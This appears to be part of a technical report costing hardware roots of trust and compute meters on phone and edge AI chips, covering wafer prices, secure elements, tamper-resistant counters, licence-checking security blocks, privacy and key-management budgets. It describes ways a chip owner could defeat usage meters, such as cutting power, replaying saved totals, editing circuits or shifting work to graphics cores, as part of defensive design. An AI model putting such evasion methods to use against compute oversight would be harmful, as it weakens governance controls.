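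Wafer price estimates vary more for 22 and 28 nm. *China wants to smash chip prices* cites a Hana Securities report that the Chinese foundry SMIC cut its 28 nm wafers from $2,500 to about $1,500. The cut was part of a wider price war in which Chinese foundries offered older processes at up to 40% below Taiwanese prices, according to TrendForce's *SMIC, Hua Hong Reportedly Pressure Taiwan Foundries with up to 40% Discount* (2024). Notebookcheck's *TSMC 3nm wafer costs surge to $18,000* cites an analyst's figure of $5,000 for a 28 nm wafer.

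A useful middle value comes from the accounts of GlobalFoundries, which owns the 22 nm process that Ciani and colleagues used. 24/7 Wall St.'s *GlobalFoundries Q3 2026* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $1.90 billion and shipments of 647,000 wafers, which is about $2,940 per wafer, or 4.2 cents per square millimetre. This average covers all of the company's processes and includes some revenue from other services, so a 22 nm wafer could cost noticeably more or less. The average has risen by about 5% since the same quarter of 2025, when the company shipped 602,000 wafers, because revenue has grown faster than shipments.

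The lowest of these prices is probably out of date. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC raises wafer prices by about 10%* reports that SMIC has reversed course and raised prices as demand for memory fills its factories. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Advises IC Designers of Mature-Node Price Hikes Effective Jan. 2027* (2026) forecasts that TSMC will also raise prices on older processes, by single-digit percentages.

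### Worked example: a phone processor

Apple's A19 Pro, the main chip in the 2025 iPhone Pro models, measures 98.6 mm² and uses a 3 nm process (Ganti, 2025, *Apple A19 Pro die shot showcases smaller profile chip*). Apple already builds a Secure Enclave into its chips, so a mandate would not add a root of trust to this one. The cost calculated here is therefore for a chip of the same size without one.

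One square millimetre is 1.0% of the A19 Pro's area and would be 0.8% of the Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5's, which is about 126.2 mm² (Ganti, 2025, *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 die shot highlights minor upgrades*). At $20,000–27,000 per wafer, a square millimetre costs 28–38 cents before yield loss.

The yield correction has two parts. Square chips don't fit neatly on a round wafer, so some silicon at the edge goes to waste. Random defects then ruin some of the complete chips, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. With areas in square millimetres, a standard approximation is:

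good chips per wafer = (70,686 ÷ die area − 942 ÷ √(2 × die area)) × e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

A wafer holds about 650 chips of 98.6 mm². At an assumed 0.001 defects per square millimetre, or one in every ten square centimetres, 589 of them work. If each chip grows to 99.6 mm², the wafer holds 643, of which 582 work. On a $27,000 wafer, the cost of a working chip rises from $45.86 to $46.39, an increase of 54 cents before rounding. On a $20,000 wafer, the increase is 40 cents. The correction multiplies the simple estimate by about 1.4.

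Even 54 cents is small compared with other changes in what phone makers pay for chips. In September 2026, TrendForce cited a report that Apple's move to 2 nm for the A20 Pro and TSMC's price increases could together raise the cost of each processor by $10–20. At 2 nm prices, a square millimetre costs 42 cents before yield loss, or 2–4% of that increase.

The wafer price can understate the cost of the added area when factories are full, as TrendForce reported they were for TSMC's 3, 4, 5 and 7 nm processes in late 2025. A chipmaker that can't buy more wafers loses the revenue from the seven good chips that no longer fit on each wafer. At an assumed price of $100 per chip, that is nearly $700 per wafer, or about $1.20 for each remaining chip. This loss occurs only during a shortage, but phone makers could reasonably object to it if a mandate took effect during one.

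### Worked example: a small 22 nm chip

The research chip that Ciani and colleagues designed measures 7.28 mm², and the embedded OpenTitan root of trust takes up 1.7 mm² of it. That is 23%, but they give the share as "about 30%" without explaining the difference. They may have compared OpenTitan with the rest of the chip, since 1.7 mm² is 30% of the remaining 5.58 mm². For a mandate, 30% is the more useful number because it measures how much the chip would grow if OpenTitan were added to it.

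At GlobalFoundries' average price, 1.7 mm² costs 7 cents. Across the full range of 22–28 nm prices, it costs 4–12 cents. Under the same assumptions as before, correcting for defects and wasted silicon at the wafer's edge changes these figures by less than 5%, because the chips are small.

Ciani and colleagues conclude that their version is too large for low-area chips, and recommend shrinking the flash and removing OTBN. OTBN takes about 11% of the block. Removing it and halving the area of the imitation flash would shrink the block to about 1.2 mm², which costs 5 cents.

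### Why the smallest chips grow the most

A root of trust needs roughly the same circuits in a large processor as in a tiny one. Signatures are just as long on a cheaper chip, and the code that checks them needs about as much memory. The table below shows the 22 nm OpenTitan block added to chips of different sizes. All silicon costs use GlobalFoundries' average, and all chip sizes except 5.58 mm² are assumed.

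| Chip area before | Silicon cost before | Growth with the 1.7 mm² block | Growth with a 1.2 mm² block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm² | $2.08 | 3% | 2% |
| 20 mm² | $0.83 | 9% | 6% |
| 5.58 mm² (the research chip) | $0.23 | 30% | 22% |
| 3 mm² | $0.12 | 57% | 40% |

The added cost is 5–7 cents in every row, so it matters more for cheaper chips. It is about 0.2% of the price of a $30 chip but 5–7% of the price of a $1 chip, which could be a large part of the maker's profit. The added area might also require a larger package, which would add cost and could be hard to fit in an earbud or a tiny sensor.

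But the percentages in the table probably overstate the problem for many products. Some small chips have to be large enough to fit the external connections around their edge, which leaves empty space in the middle. A root of trust could fit there without making the chip larger. A designer can also avoid building a separate block by using the chip's main processor and memory for most of the work, and adding only fuses, fixed start-up code and a few accelerators. The $1–2 ESP32-S3 microcontroller supports secure boot and protects a signing key, which would hardly be possible at that price if these features always required an OpenTitan-sized block.

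Running the security code and the application on the same processor saves area but weakens isolation. Caliptra and OpenTitan have their own processor and memory, so a flaw in the main firmware doesn't directly expose their keys. The added area therefore depends on how much isolation a regulator decides a cheap chip needs. For a fully separate block, 1.2–1.7 mm² at 22 nm is a sensible estimate, but a shared design could add a small fraction of that.

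Older processes make the block larger, but their silicon is so much cheaper that the block costs less. A Caliptra-sized block of 0.5 mm² costs about 11 cents at 5 nm, while the 1.7 mm² OpenTitan costs 7 cents at 22 nm. The block is relatively expensive on the newest processes because fuses and memory shrink much less than logic does.

### Using a separate secure element

A maker that can't change its chip can put a secure element next to it on the circuit board. The unit prices below are assumptions, because large buyers negotiate their own prices. A real cost estimate would need quotations.

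| Option | Cost per device |
|---|---|
| Root of trust inside a 22 nm chip | $0.04–0.12 in silicon |
| Root of trust inside a 3 nm chip, 1 mm² | $0.40–0.54 in silicon, after yield loss |
| Simple secure element, such as Microchip's ATECC608 family | $0.50–1.00 (assumed), plus $0.05–0.10 for mounting (assumed) |
| Separate TPM | $1.50–3.00 (assumed), plus $0.05–0.10 for mounting (assumed) |

The comparison makes integration look somewhat cheaper than it is, because a secure element's price includes packaging, testing, firmware and the seller's profit, while the silicon figures include none of these. Integration also requires engineering work and a new set of manufacturing masks. If these cost $3 million (assumed) and integration saved 63 cents per device, the maker would have to sell nearly five million devices to recover the money. A small camera company would therefore probably choose the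 secure element, while a chipmaker with large sales would integrate.

An extra 75 cents is 2.5% of the price of a $30 camera, but half the price of the main chip in a device built around a $1.50 microcontroller. This addition matters much more than the silicon cost, and it falls on the makers least able to spread the cost of a new design.

A secure element can protect a key well, but it also gives weaker evidence of which firmware is running, because it usually depends on the main chip to report this. An owner who controls the main chip can send the secure element the hash of approved firmware while running something else. The owner might also tamper with the wires between the two chips, or move the secure element to another board. SemiAnalysis gives this as a reason for putting Caliptra inside the main chip, where such attacks are much harder. To make the secure element's signature trustworthy,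 the main chip needs at least some fixed start-up code that measures the firmware before the owner can interfere. An accelerator without such code would still need its silicon redesigned, even with a secure element.

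## Working out what metering would take on a small chip

Counting a neural processor's operations costs almost nothing, and many chips already do it, but protecting the count from the chip's owner is harder. On a phone or laptop with a working root of trust, a basic meter would probably need no more than about 5 cents of extra silicon. Most of the stronger designs that researchers have proposed for data-centre chips would not work well on small chips.

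### What a meter has to do

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a chip collect its meter readings inside a protected environment before signing them. A chip can put a valid signature on a false count, so a meter also has to count all the work, keep the total when the power goes off, and stop the owner from resetting it. The root of trust costed in the previous section can do the signing, but the other functions are new.

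Most meters would count busy cycles and convert them:

operations ≤ busy cycles × multiply-adds per cycle × 2

The 2 is there because a multiplication and an addition count as separate operations. The result is an upper limit, since some of the multipliers may be idle during a busy cycle. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) reports measurements for Arm's Ethos-U55, a very small neural processor. An object-detection model kept it busy for 32,250,950 cycles. If the processor does 128 multiply-adds per cycle (assumed), that is at most 8.3 billion operations. A model that recognises handwritten digits kept it busy for only 38,055 cycles, about 5% of the measured time. A meter that counted all the time the processor was switched on would therefore greatly overstate the work.

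### Counters that small neural processors already have

Arm's Ethos-U designs are a useful test case because they appear in many inexpensive products. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) mentions wearables, security cameras, medical devices and driver monitoring. In its manual for the slightly larger U65, Arm (2022) documents a 48-bit counter for clock cycles and four 32-bit counters that software can assign to different events. These events include memory reads, memory writes, and cycles in which the multiplying unit is active, with separate options for 8-bit and 16-bit work.

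The U65 therefore already counts roughly what a meter needs, but it does not protect the count. Software can zero the counters by writing to a control register, and any reset of the neural processor also clears them. One setting lets the compiled model pause the counters while it runs. At an assumed clock speed of 1 GHz, a 32-bit counter overflows after 4.3 seconds of continuous work, and the 48-bit counter overflows after a little over three days. Arm warns that the processor is designed on the assumption that any host software with access to it is trustworthy, which would not be a safe assumption under a mandate.

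The Linux driver works on the same assumption. The newer U85 has eight event counters instead of four, according to *accel* (Herring, 2026), a patch that adds counter support to the driver. The driver zeroes the counters whenever it starts a monitoring session and keeps the running totals in ordinary memory. If the neural processor has already powered down when a session ends, the driver can skip the final reading.

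Apple's Neural Engine has more counters, but Apple's software disables them for third-party apps. Bryngelson (2026) reverse-engineered the engine in *Apple Neural Engine* and found 24 counters for each task, including compute cycles, 8-bit and 16-bit cycles, data movement and energy. Even with the counters disabled, outsiders can read the engine's total energy use and memory traffic. Bryngelson measured 0.37–0.5 picojoules per operation on an M1, so one joule corresponds to 2.0–2.7 trillion operations. That range is too wide for a meter, but an inspector could use it to check whether a reported count is plausible.

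### Protecting the count

A 64-bit counter solves the overflow problem, since at 1 GHz it would take more than 500 years to overflow. Assuming it needs roughly 1,000 gate equivalents, it would cost about a thousandth of a cent at 22 nm. The designer must also ensure that only the root of trust can reset it.

Preserving the total through a power loss is harder, because modern processors usually have no rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power. The chip could save a signed total in the device's flash storage, but the owner could copy that storage and restore it later, and the old total would still have a valid signature. To detect this, the chip needs a protected counter that goes up with every save. Phones and laptops generally have one, but only some edge accelerators do.

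The chip also can't save the total to flash every time the neural processor powers down. At an assumed 1,000 power-downs a day, five years of use would take 1.8 million writes, and flash cells may wear out after 100,000 (also assumed). Saving once an hour takes only 43,800 writes. Between saves, the chip can hold the total in a few registers that stay powered while the neural processor sleeps. An owner could then hide up to an hour's work by cutting the power just before a save. A simple remedy is to add an hour of full-speed use to the total after any shutdown that left the chip no time to save.

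Chips with no protected counter could record usage with one-time fuses. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calculates that about 2,000 fuse bits are enough to record one event a day for five years. A meter could instead burn one bit for each fixed amount of computing. A 40-TOPS processor running continuously for five years would perform about 6.3 × 10²¹ operations, so each of the 2,000 bits would have to cover 22 hours of full-speed work. The chip should burn each bit at the start of its 22 hours, because otherwise an owner could cut the power after 21 hours and leave that work unrecorded. However, every restart would then use up a bit, which limits the chip to about one restart a day over the five years. Petrie also notes that burning the bits requires a high voltage from outside the circuit, which an attacker might be able to disconnect.

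### Ansari's rating and the data-centre designs

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 governance mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. It places on-chip metering under "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari relies on two earlier assessments. Barnett and colleagues found low technological readiness and no functional prototypes. Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

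The rating is cautious because Ansari uses the more conservative assessment wherever sources disagree. It is also for data-centre accelerators, whose owners may have a government's resources. A meter that only has to deter ordinary phone owners would probably be easier to build than the rating suggests.

Ansari compares three designs: reusing performance counters, adding a guarantee processor, and spreading many small licence-checking blocks across the chip.

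Reusing performance counters is the cheapest option. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and power use, so a designer could add logic that compares these counts with a limit in a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest design against someone determined to cheat, because firmware can access the counters and they were designed for debugging. It could still be adequate for domestic regulation of cooperative companies.

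This design carries over to phones better than the others. Phones already have the counters and a root of trust that could sign them. They lack a wider counter, a reset that ordinary software can't trigger, and a private connection between the counter and the root of trust. On many Android phones, though, the trusted environment runs on the main processor, using TrustZone. Ansari cites recent tests that found architectural flaws and crashes in such environments, so a separate security processor would be a safer place for the meter.

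*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, the guarantee processor. This is a separate processor that monitors an accelerator's work, inside an enclosure that either shows signs of tampering or disables the chip in response. In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor. The paper suggests building it into the network card, because a third party could replace that card without redesigning the accelerator.

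A phone's neural processor exchanges data with memory it shares with the processor and graphics cores, over wires inside the same chip rather than through a network card. A guarantee processor would have to sit between the neural processor and the shared memory, so only the chipmaker could add it, as part of a new design. Ansari calls the slowdown from handling all this traffic an open question even for data-centre chips.

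Encryption gives some idea of that cost. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to encrypt data that leaves the enclosure, and estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would use the equivalent of 11% of its computing power. A 40-TOPS laptop processor with an assumed 100 GB per second of memory traffic would need 7.5 trillion operations per second, or 19% of its computing power. The share is higher because small chips move more data per operation. Dedicated circuits would be more efficient than this estimate implies, and a meter that only counts could omit encryption.

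The enclosure is probably too expensive for a small chip. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical conditions, or 5% if regulations required it. A 5% increase on a $40,000 accelerator is $2,000, which could pay for a sensor mesh and tamper circuits, but on a $30 edge accelerator it is only $1.50.

Metering is simpler in one respect on a small chip, because a phone that runs a model on its own needs only a single running total. In a data centre, thousands of accelerators contribute to one model, so adding up their totals can count the same work twice. To avoid this, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that each guarantee processor attach a signed "receipt" to its results, listing the computing that went into them.

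### Scaling down Petrie's security blocks

The design with many small blocks comes from Petrie, who proposes to spread thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, across a chip. Each block controls some essential function, such as an addition or the routing of data, and holds a usage allowance:

1. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authority, usually through the chip's owner.
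3. The authority signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working.

This avoids the storage problem, because cutting the power only destroys the owner's remaining allowance. The authority can also add up the licences it has issued to a chip to get an upper limit on how much the chip has computed. However, phones power down their neural processors between tasks, so the blocks would have to either stay powered or get new licences many times a day. A phone that restarted on a plane couldn't use its neural processor until the plane landed.

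Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion but would be a large share of a small chip's total. The costs below exclude yield loss, assume four transistors per gate equivalent, and use the gate sizes and wafer prices from the previous section.

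| Blocks | Transistors | Share of an H100 | Share of a 5-billion-transistor chip | Share of a 1-billion-transistor chip | Silicon cost at 5 nm | Silicon cost at 22 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 million | 0.5% | 8% | 40% | $0.90–1.03 | $1.20 |
| 1,000 | 40 million | 0.05% | 0.8% | 4% | $0.09–0.10 | $0.12 |
| 100 | 4 million | 0.005% | 0.08% | 0.4% | $0.01 | $0.01 |

The blocks would take up a smaller share of a large phone chip than of the two small chips in the table. Apple's A17 Pro has 19 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 2% of it. But the blocks only need to guard the neural processor. If we assume a chip with 5 billion transistors, a tenth of them in the neural processor, the blocks would be 80% as large as the circuits they protect.

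Using 100 blocks cuts the cost by 99% but weakens the protection. Petrie relies on redundancy against two kinds of physical attack. An attacker could disturb the chip's voltage or fire a laser at it to try to make blocks skip their checks, but this is very unlikely to work on enough blocks when thousands of them check at random times. An attacker could also rewire individual blocks with a focused ion beam, which can cut and join microscopic wires. Disabling most of 10,000 blocks this way would take thousands of precise edits on every chip, while disabling most of 100 would take about 51. A chip with few blocks may also leave some paths through the processor unguarded.

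For a cheap chip this loss may not matter much. Ansari argues that tamper resistance only has to make cheating more expensive than complying, at least for companies and other non-state actors. If we assume each edit costs $100, 51 edits cost $5,100, far more than a phone chip is worth. Even ten blocks would probably be enough, but this reasoning applies only to attacks that an attacker has to repeat on every chip. If all the blocks share a design flaw, or if a thief steals the authority's signing key, the number of blocks makes no difference.

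Cheap chips also lose the protection of very fine wiring, which doesn't depend on the number of blocks. Petrie points out that the wires on chips made below about 7 nm are too fine for the most common ion-beam tools to edit. Many edge accelerators use 22 or 28 nm processes, which are much easier to edit.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough, because a secure block also needs circuits to detect voltage glitches and to hide its calculations from anyone measuring its power use. The basic design seems not to need the second kind of circuit, since it only checks licences, which, like secure boot, requires no private key. But Petrie also suggests that the blocks could produce a signed log of the work they have allowed, which is closer to real metering. Each block would then need a private key, so both parts of Ansari's objection would apply.

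### AI work outside the neural processor

A meter on the neural processor alone misses the AI work that other parts of the chip do. On Apple devices, most apps run AI models through a framework called Core ML, which can split one model between the processor cores, the graphics cores and the Neural Engine. Bryngelson found that Core ML doesn't report to the app which of them it used. Arm's software similarly uses the main processor for any part of a model that the Ethos can't run.

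A meter on the Neural Engine alone can miss a large share of a chip's computing power. Bryngelson measured about 12 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the Neural Engine of an M1 Max laptop chip, or a TPP of 192. Apple rates the same chip's graphics cores at 10.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 333. A meter on the engine would cover little more than a third of the two combined. It would do especially badly on chatbots, because the graphics cores generate text faster. The speed of text generation depends mostly on how quickly the chip can read the model from memory. An owner could also avoid the meter by running everything on the graphics cores.

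A simple count that included the graphics cores would overstate AI use, because those cores also draw games and video. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training in data centres with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work. Sorting work this way on a phone would mean collecting more information about what the owner is doing.

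The extra circuitry for a chip-wide meter would be small. *A Centralized Performance Monitoring Architecture for Heterogeneous Multicore SoCs* (2026) describes a small monitoring processor with its own memory and up to 32 counters. The published design lets system software configure the counters, which a governance version would have to prevent. The processor uses the open-source Ibex core, and OpenTitan's heavily protected version of that core takes about 0.075 mm² at 22 nm. Assuming some additional area for memory, the monitor might need 0.1 mm², which would cost 0.4 cents at 22 nm. The same circuit would be smaller at 3 nm, so 0.1 mm² is a safe upper limit there too, and that area would cost 4–5 cents after yield loss. These figures exclude the wiring to each part of the chip and the engineering work. For any product that sells in small numbers, the engineering would probably cost more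 than the silicon.

### Battery life

Counting uses very little power. Assuming a counter uses 1 picojoule per cycle, it draws 1 milliwatt at 1 GHz while the neural processor is working. Bryngelson measured about 2.3 watts for Apple's Neural Engine under sustained load, so the counter would add about 0.04% to that. The meter doesn't need to keep the neural processor awake, since a sleeping processor has no work to count.

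The other costs can be estimated for a phone with a 54,000-joule battery. All the inputs are assumed:

| Function | Energy per day |
|---|---|
| Registers that stay powered all day, at 10 microwatts | 0.9 joules |
| 24 saves, at 0.01 joules each | 0.2 joules |
| One signed report over the mobile network | 5 joules |
| Total | 6.1 joules |

These 6.1 joules a day are 0.01% of the phone's battery, or about ten seconds of use from a charge that lasts a day, which the owner would not notice. The same daily use would alone drain a sensor's coin battery, which holds roughly 2,400 joules, in about 13 months. For such devices, a monthly report would make more sense than a daily one.

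A guarantee processor that encrypted all memory traffic would use much more energy. If the neural processor ran at 2.3 watts for an hour a day and encryption added 19% to that power draw, the extra 1,570 joules would use about 3% of the phone's charge.

### Privacy

Usage records from a phone are more sensitive than those from a data centre because they describe one person's behaviour. A phone's neural processor runs when its owner takes a photo, dictates a message or unlocks the screen with their face, so an hourly log would show roughly when the owner sleeps. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could help governments expand surveillance, and Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. A report that identifies the chip would also conflict with Android's current rules against permanent identifiers.

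One reply is that the chip doesn't have to report its total. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor check a rule on the device and issue a signed certificate showing only that the owner has complied. For example, a 40-TOPS processor can perform about 10²⁰ operations in a month at full speed. If the limit were a tenth of that, nearly all phones could send the same certificate every month, and nobody would learn when or how their owners used them. This answers most of the objection if the report carries no permanent identifier, but without one, a regulator couldn't easily tell which phones had stopped reporting.

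Another difficulty is that a firmware update could make the chip report more. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring several independent parties to approve each update, or building some limits permanently into the hardware. A permanent limit would protect owners best, but the maker could never fix a security flaw in that part of the chip.

O'Gara and colleagues would avoid most of these problems by limiting the mechanisms to frontier AI development. They cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023 (fewer than one in 400,000). A rule covering only those chips would require no usage records from personal devices.

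## Budgeting for firmware, keys and years of updates

A chipmaker that starts with no security features would probably spend $8–16 million over seven years on the engineering, key handling and updates that a root of trust needs. The extra silicon for ten million small chips would cost only about $0.7 million, at the earlier estimate of 7 cents per chip. Most of the $8–16 million pays for staff after the chip goes on sale.

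Apple, Google and the larger chipmakers already pay for nearly all of this work, so a mandate would add little to their budgets beyond firmware for the meter. Edge-chip makers that have never run such a programme would pay the full amount. The staffing levels below are assumptions, as is the cost of $250,000 per engineer-year, which is close to the $240,000 the Congressional Budget Office allows for each federal employee.

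| Item | Resources (assumed) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Integrating and verifying the root of trust | 4–8 engineer-years | $1.0–2.0 million, once |
| Writing and testing boot firmware | 2–4 engineer-years | $0.5–1.0 million, once |
| Setting up signing and factory keys | Equipment, procedures and training | $0.2–0.5 million, once |
| Guarding the keys | Half a post to one post | $0.13–0.25 million a year |
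| Running the attestation service | 1–2 posts | $0.25–0.5 million a year |
| Issuing updates | 2–4 posts | $0.5–1.0 million a year |
| Loading an identity into each chip | Test time and certificates | $0.05–0.50 per chip |

The one-off items cost $1.7–3.5 million, and the annual items cost $6.1–12.3 million over seven years. These figures exclude certification fees and the per-chip cost of loading identities.

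### Integrating the root of trust

Companies that sell ready-made root-of-trust designs usually negotiate their prices in private. A licence might add $0.5–1 million and a few cents per chip (both assumed). Caliptra, the open design for data-centre chips, has no licence fee, but a chipmaker still has to complete it. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification*, the chipmaker must supply:

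- memories, fuses and clock circuits suited to its manufacturing process
- a source of physical noise for generating random numbers
- a 256-bit key that hides each chip's secret while it sits in the fuses
- a 512-bit key that authenticates the chip's certificate request in the factory

The chipmaker ideally adds both keys just before it finalises the design, and must restrict who knows them. The 256-bit key is normally the same in every chip of a design, so a leak would weaken all of them. Caliptra's developers validated it only at 400 MHz, so a chipmaker that wants another speed must do its own checks. Axiado, a chip company that integrated Caliptra, describes adding fuses, memory and a circuit that derives a unique secret from tiny manufacturing differences.

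The open design saves the work of inventing and reviewing the block. Designing something comparable might take 20–40 engineer-years, or $5–10 million (assumed). The Caliptra project also offers reference boot code, emulators for testing firmware before the chip is made, and a shared process for handling vulnerabilities, according to its 2025 slides. The cost of outside review is shared too. Microsoft hired a security firm to assess an early version in 2023, as NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) records. In CHIPS Alliance's *Open source and CI-driven RTL testing and verification*, the engineering firm Antmicro describes automated tests that it built with Google for Caliptra's processor core.

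Integration still costs money. Antmicro, for example, sells help with root-of-trust projects, according to RISC-V International's *Adding Physical Memory Protection to the VeeR EL2 RISC-V Core*. The savings also shrink if a vendor changes the design, because CHIPS Alliance intends vendors to adopt the code unmodified, and existing tests and audits don't automatically cover an altered version.

### Adapting Caliptra to a phone or camera

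A vendor adapting Caliptra for a phone or camera can't easily avoid some changes. In a server, a management chip on the circuit board typically sends Caliptra its firmware at start-up. A phone or camera has no such chip, so its vendor would probably use Caliptra's passive mode, in which the main chip's boot code reads the firmware from storage and hands it over. Caliptra then checks its own firmware and attests to the rest, but the main chip has to enforce secure boot for the rest. The vendor also has to write the update and recovery functions, because CHIPS Alliance leaves those to other parts of the system in this mode.

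Caliptra's protection against factory leaks would be difficult to use on consumer products. If someone steals a chip's original secret during production, a data-centre owner can burn new random data into one of two spare fuse slots and register the resulting identity. Few consumers would do this, so the device maker or brand would have to, and doing it in the factory would expose the new secret to some of the people who could have stolen the original.

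The threat model would also need to change. Caliptra is designed to resist attackers who have the chip in hand, but not attacks that open the chip's package. That exclusion is reasonable in a guarded data centre, but for chips in their owners' hands, a regulator would have to accept the risk or pay for more protection. Caliptra's certificates also contain a permanent device identifier, which would conflict with Android's privacy rules unless another service stood between the phone and the verifier.

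### Loading identities and guarding keys

Caliptra's factory process gives a fair idea of what any chip would need:

1. The chip or an external device generates a random secret, and the factory burns it into the chip's fuses.
2. The chip derives a key pair from the secret and sends out a certificate request containing the public key.
3. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that holds the manufacturer's signing key, signs the certificate.
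4. The factory stores the signature, preferably in fuses, so that the device can reconstruct the certificate later.

If this takes 1.5 seconds on a test machine that costs 3 cents a second (both assumed), it adds 4.5 cents per chip. The certificates are cheap in bulk. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges $400 a month for a certificate authority, and its price per certificate falls from $0.75 to $0.001 with volume. Google Cloud charges up to $200 a month, and its price per certificate falls from $0.50 to $0.001.

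Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement & Addendum* (2024) gives another published price, for the keys that televisions and players use to protect video sent over a cable. A manufacturer pays $15,000 a year plus $3,000 for 10,000 key sets, $7,500 for 100,000 or $15,000 for a million. These keys do a different job from attestation keys, but every device needs its own set. The table gives the cost per device if a maker orders everything in one month and pays either the year's HDCP fee or one month's authority fee.

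| Devices | HDCP keys | AWS certificates | Google certificates, higher tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.80 | $0.43 | $0.52 |
| 100,000 | $0.23 | $0.04 | $0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.03 | $0.005 | $0.03 |

A small maker could instead buy a secure element with its keys already loaded. Microchip's *ATECC608C* lists most versions of the blank part at $0.49–0.59 in quantities of 5,000 or more, near the bottom of the range assumed in the silicon estimate. Microchip's *ATECC608B-TNGACT* lists a similar part with keys at $1.02 in multiples of 2,000. Blank parts with the same connection cost about $0.54–0.58 in that quantity, so loading the keys seems to add about 45 cents. This is a rough proxy, because the loaded part is from an older generation and works with one company's network service.

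Cheap devices already carry factory-installed identities. Silicon Labs' *Matter Device Attestation* explains that every product using Matter, a smart-home standard, needs a unique certificate and private key, installed in the factory under an approved authority. The scheme covers inexpensive plugs and light bulbs, so unit cost is probably not a fundamental obstacle. However, a Matter controller checks the certificate when someone adds the device to a home network, which establishes that the product is genuine but not what firmware it is running a year later. SSL.com, one of the approved issuers, offers certificates for millions of units in its *Matter DAC* but gives prices only on request.

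Keeping keys secure costs more than the certificates because so many people handle a cheap product. Microchip, which sells a service that addresses this risk, warns that unprotected key loading can expose keys to contract manufacturers, machine operators and other companies' software. In Microchip's *Secure Provisioning of TrustCUSTOM*, each factory generates its own key pair inside a security module, and the customer encrypts a separate file for each factory. An intercepted file is useless without access to that factory's module.

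The television industry takes security failures seriously enough to set contract damages that might bankrupt a small camera brand. CI Plus LLP's *CI Plus Device Interim License Agreement* (2025), which covers devices that accept pay-TV modules, makes a manufacturer liable for €1 million if its products fail to protect keys. Digital Content Protection sets damages of $1–8 million for material breaches of its robustness rules.

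### Running the attestation service

Checking a device's attestation signature takes very little computing. Maintaining the list of approved firmware is more work, because a brand that updates each of its 50 models four times a year would accumulate 1,400 approved versions over seven years.

Certificate authorities can handle the number of certificates required. AWS (2025) raised its limit to 100 million certificates per authority and keeps the signing keys in certified security modules. At one certificate each, twelve authorities could therefore cover a year's 1.2 billion phones, for $57,600 a year in authority fees.

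Revocation checks could be much more expensive, depending on the method. AWS charges $0.06 a month for each certificate that someone queries, plus $0.20 per 100,000 queries. If 100 million devices each reported monthly, the certificate charge would be $72 million a year and the query charge $2,400. Over seven years, the checks would cost about $5 per device, far more than the silicon.

A large vendor would surely avoid that price. It could publish a list of revoked certificates, which a verifier downloads once and searches locally. Caliptra's serial numbers are 20 bytes long, so a list of 100,000 would take up 2 MB. The budget above assumes that the vendor publishes such a list or runs its own status server. It also assumes that the verifier is one organisation. If every app or shop could query every device, the load would be harder to predict.

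### How long support lasts

Makers' existing promises are a useful baseline, because a mandate adds update costs only for the years beyond them.

| Products | Published support period |
|---|---|
| Samsung flagship phones since the Galaxy S24 | Seven years of security updates |
| Google Pixel phones since the Pixel 8 | Seven years of security updates |
| iPhones, in Apple's UK disclosures | At least five years from first sale |
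| Microsoft Surface computers released since 2021 | Six years of firmware and driver updates |
| Chromebooks released since 2021 | Ten years of automatic updates |
| Espressif's development software for microcontrollers | 30 months for each stable version |

Espressif's 30-month figure covers the software that product makers build on, so owners of finished devices get no guarantee from it. Espressif also commits to supplying its chips for far longer than that, so product makers must keep moving to newer versions of the software.

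The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, requires makers of most connected products to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Makers that sell in Europe will therefore have to pay for some of this work even without a chip mandate.

In another respect, seven years is too short, because a chip often stays on sale for years after its launch and each new product starts its own support period. If a vendor sells a camera chip for five years and supports the last cameras for another five, it needs ten years of firmware. The annual items in the budget would then total $8.8–17.5 million.

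### Failures that cost the most

Even large companies sometimes lose control of their signing keys. In 2023, attackers who had broken into the PC maker MSI published its firmware-signing keys, along with keys for a start-up check that relies on fuses that can be set only once. A vendor can prepare for a lost or leaked key by burning the hashes of several keys into the chip. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra supports this, so a chip can revoke one key and move to the next. But the revocation has to reach the device, and an owner who wants to cheat has a reason to block it.

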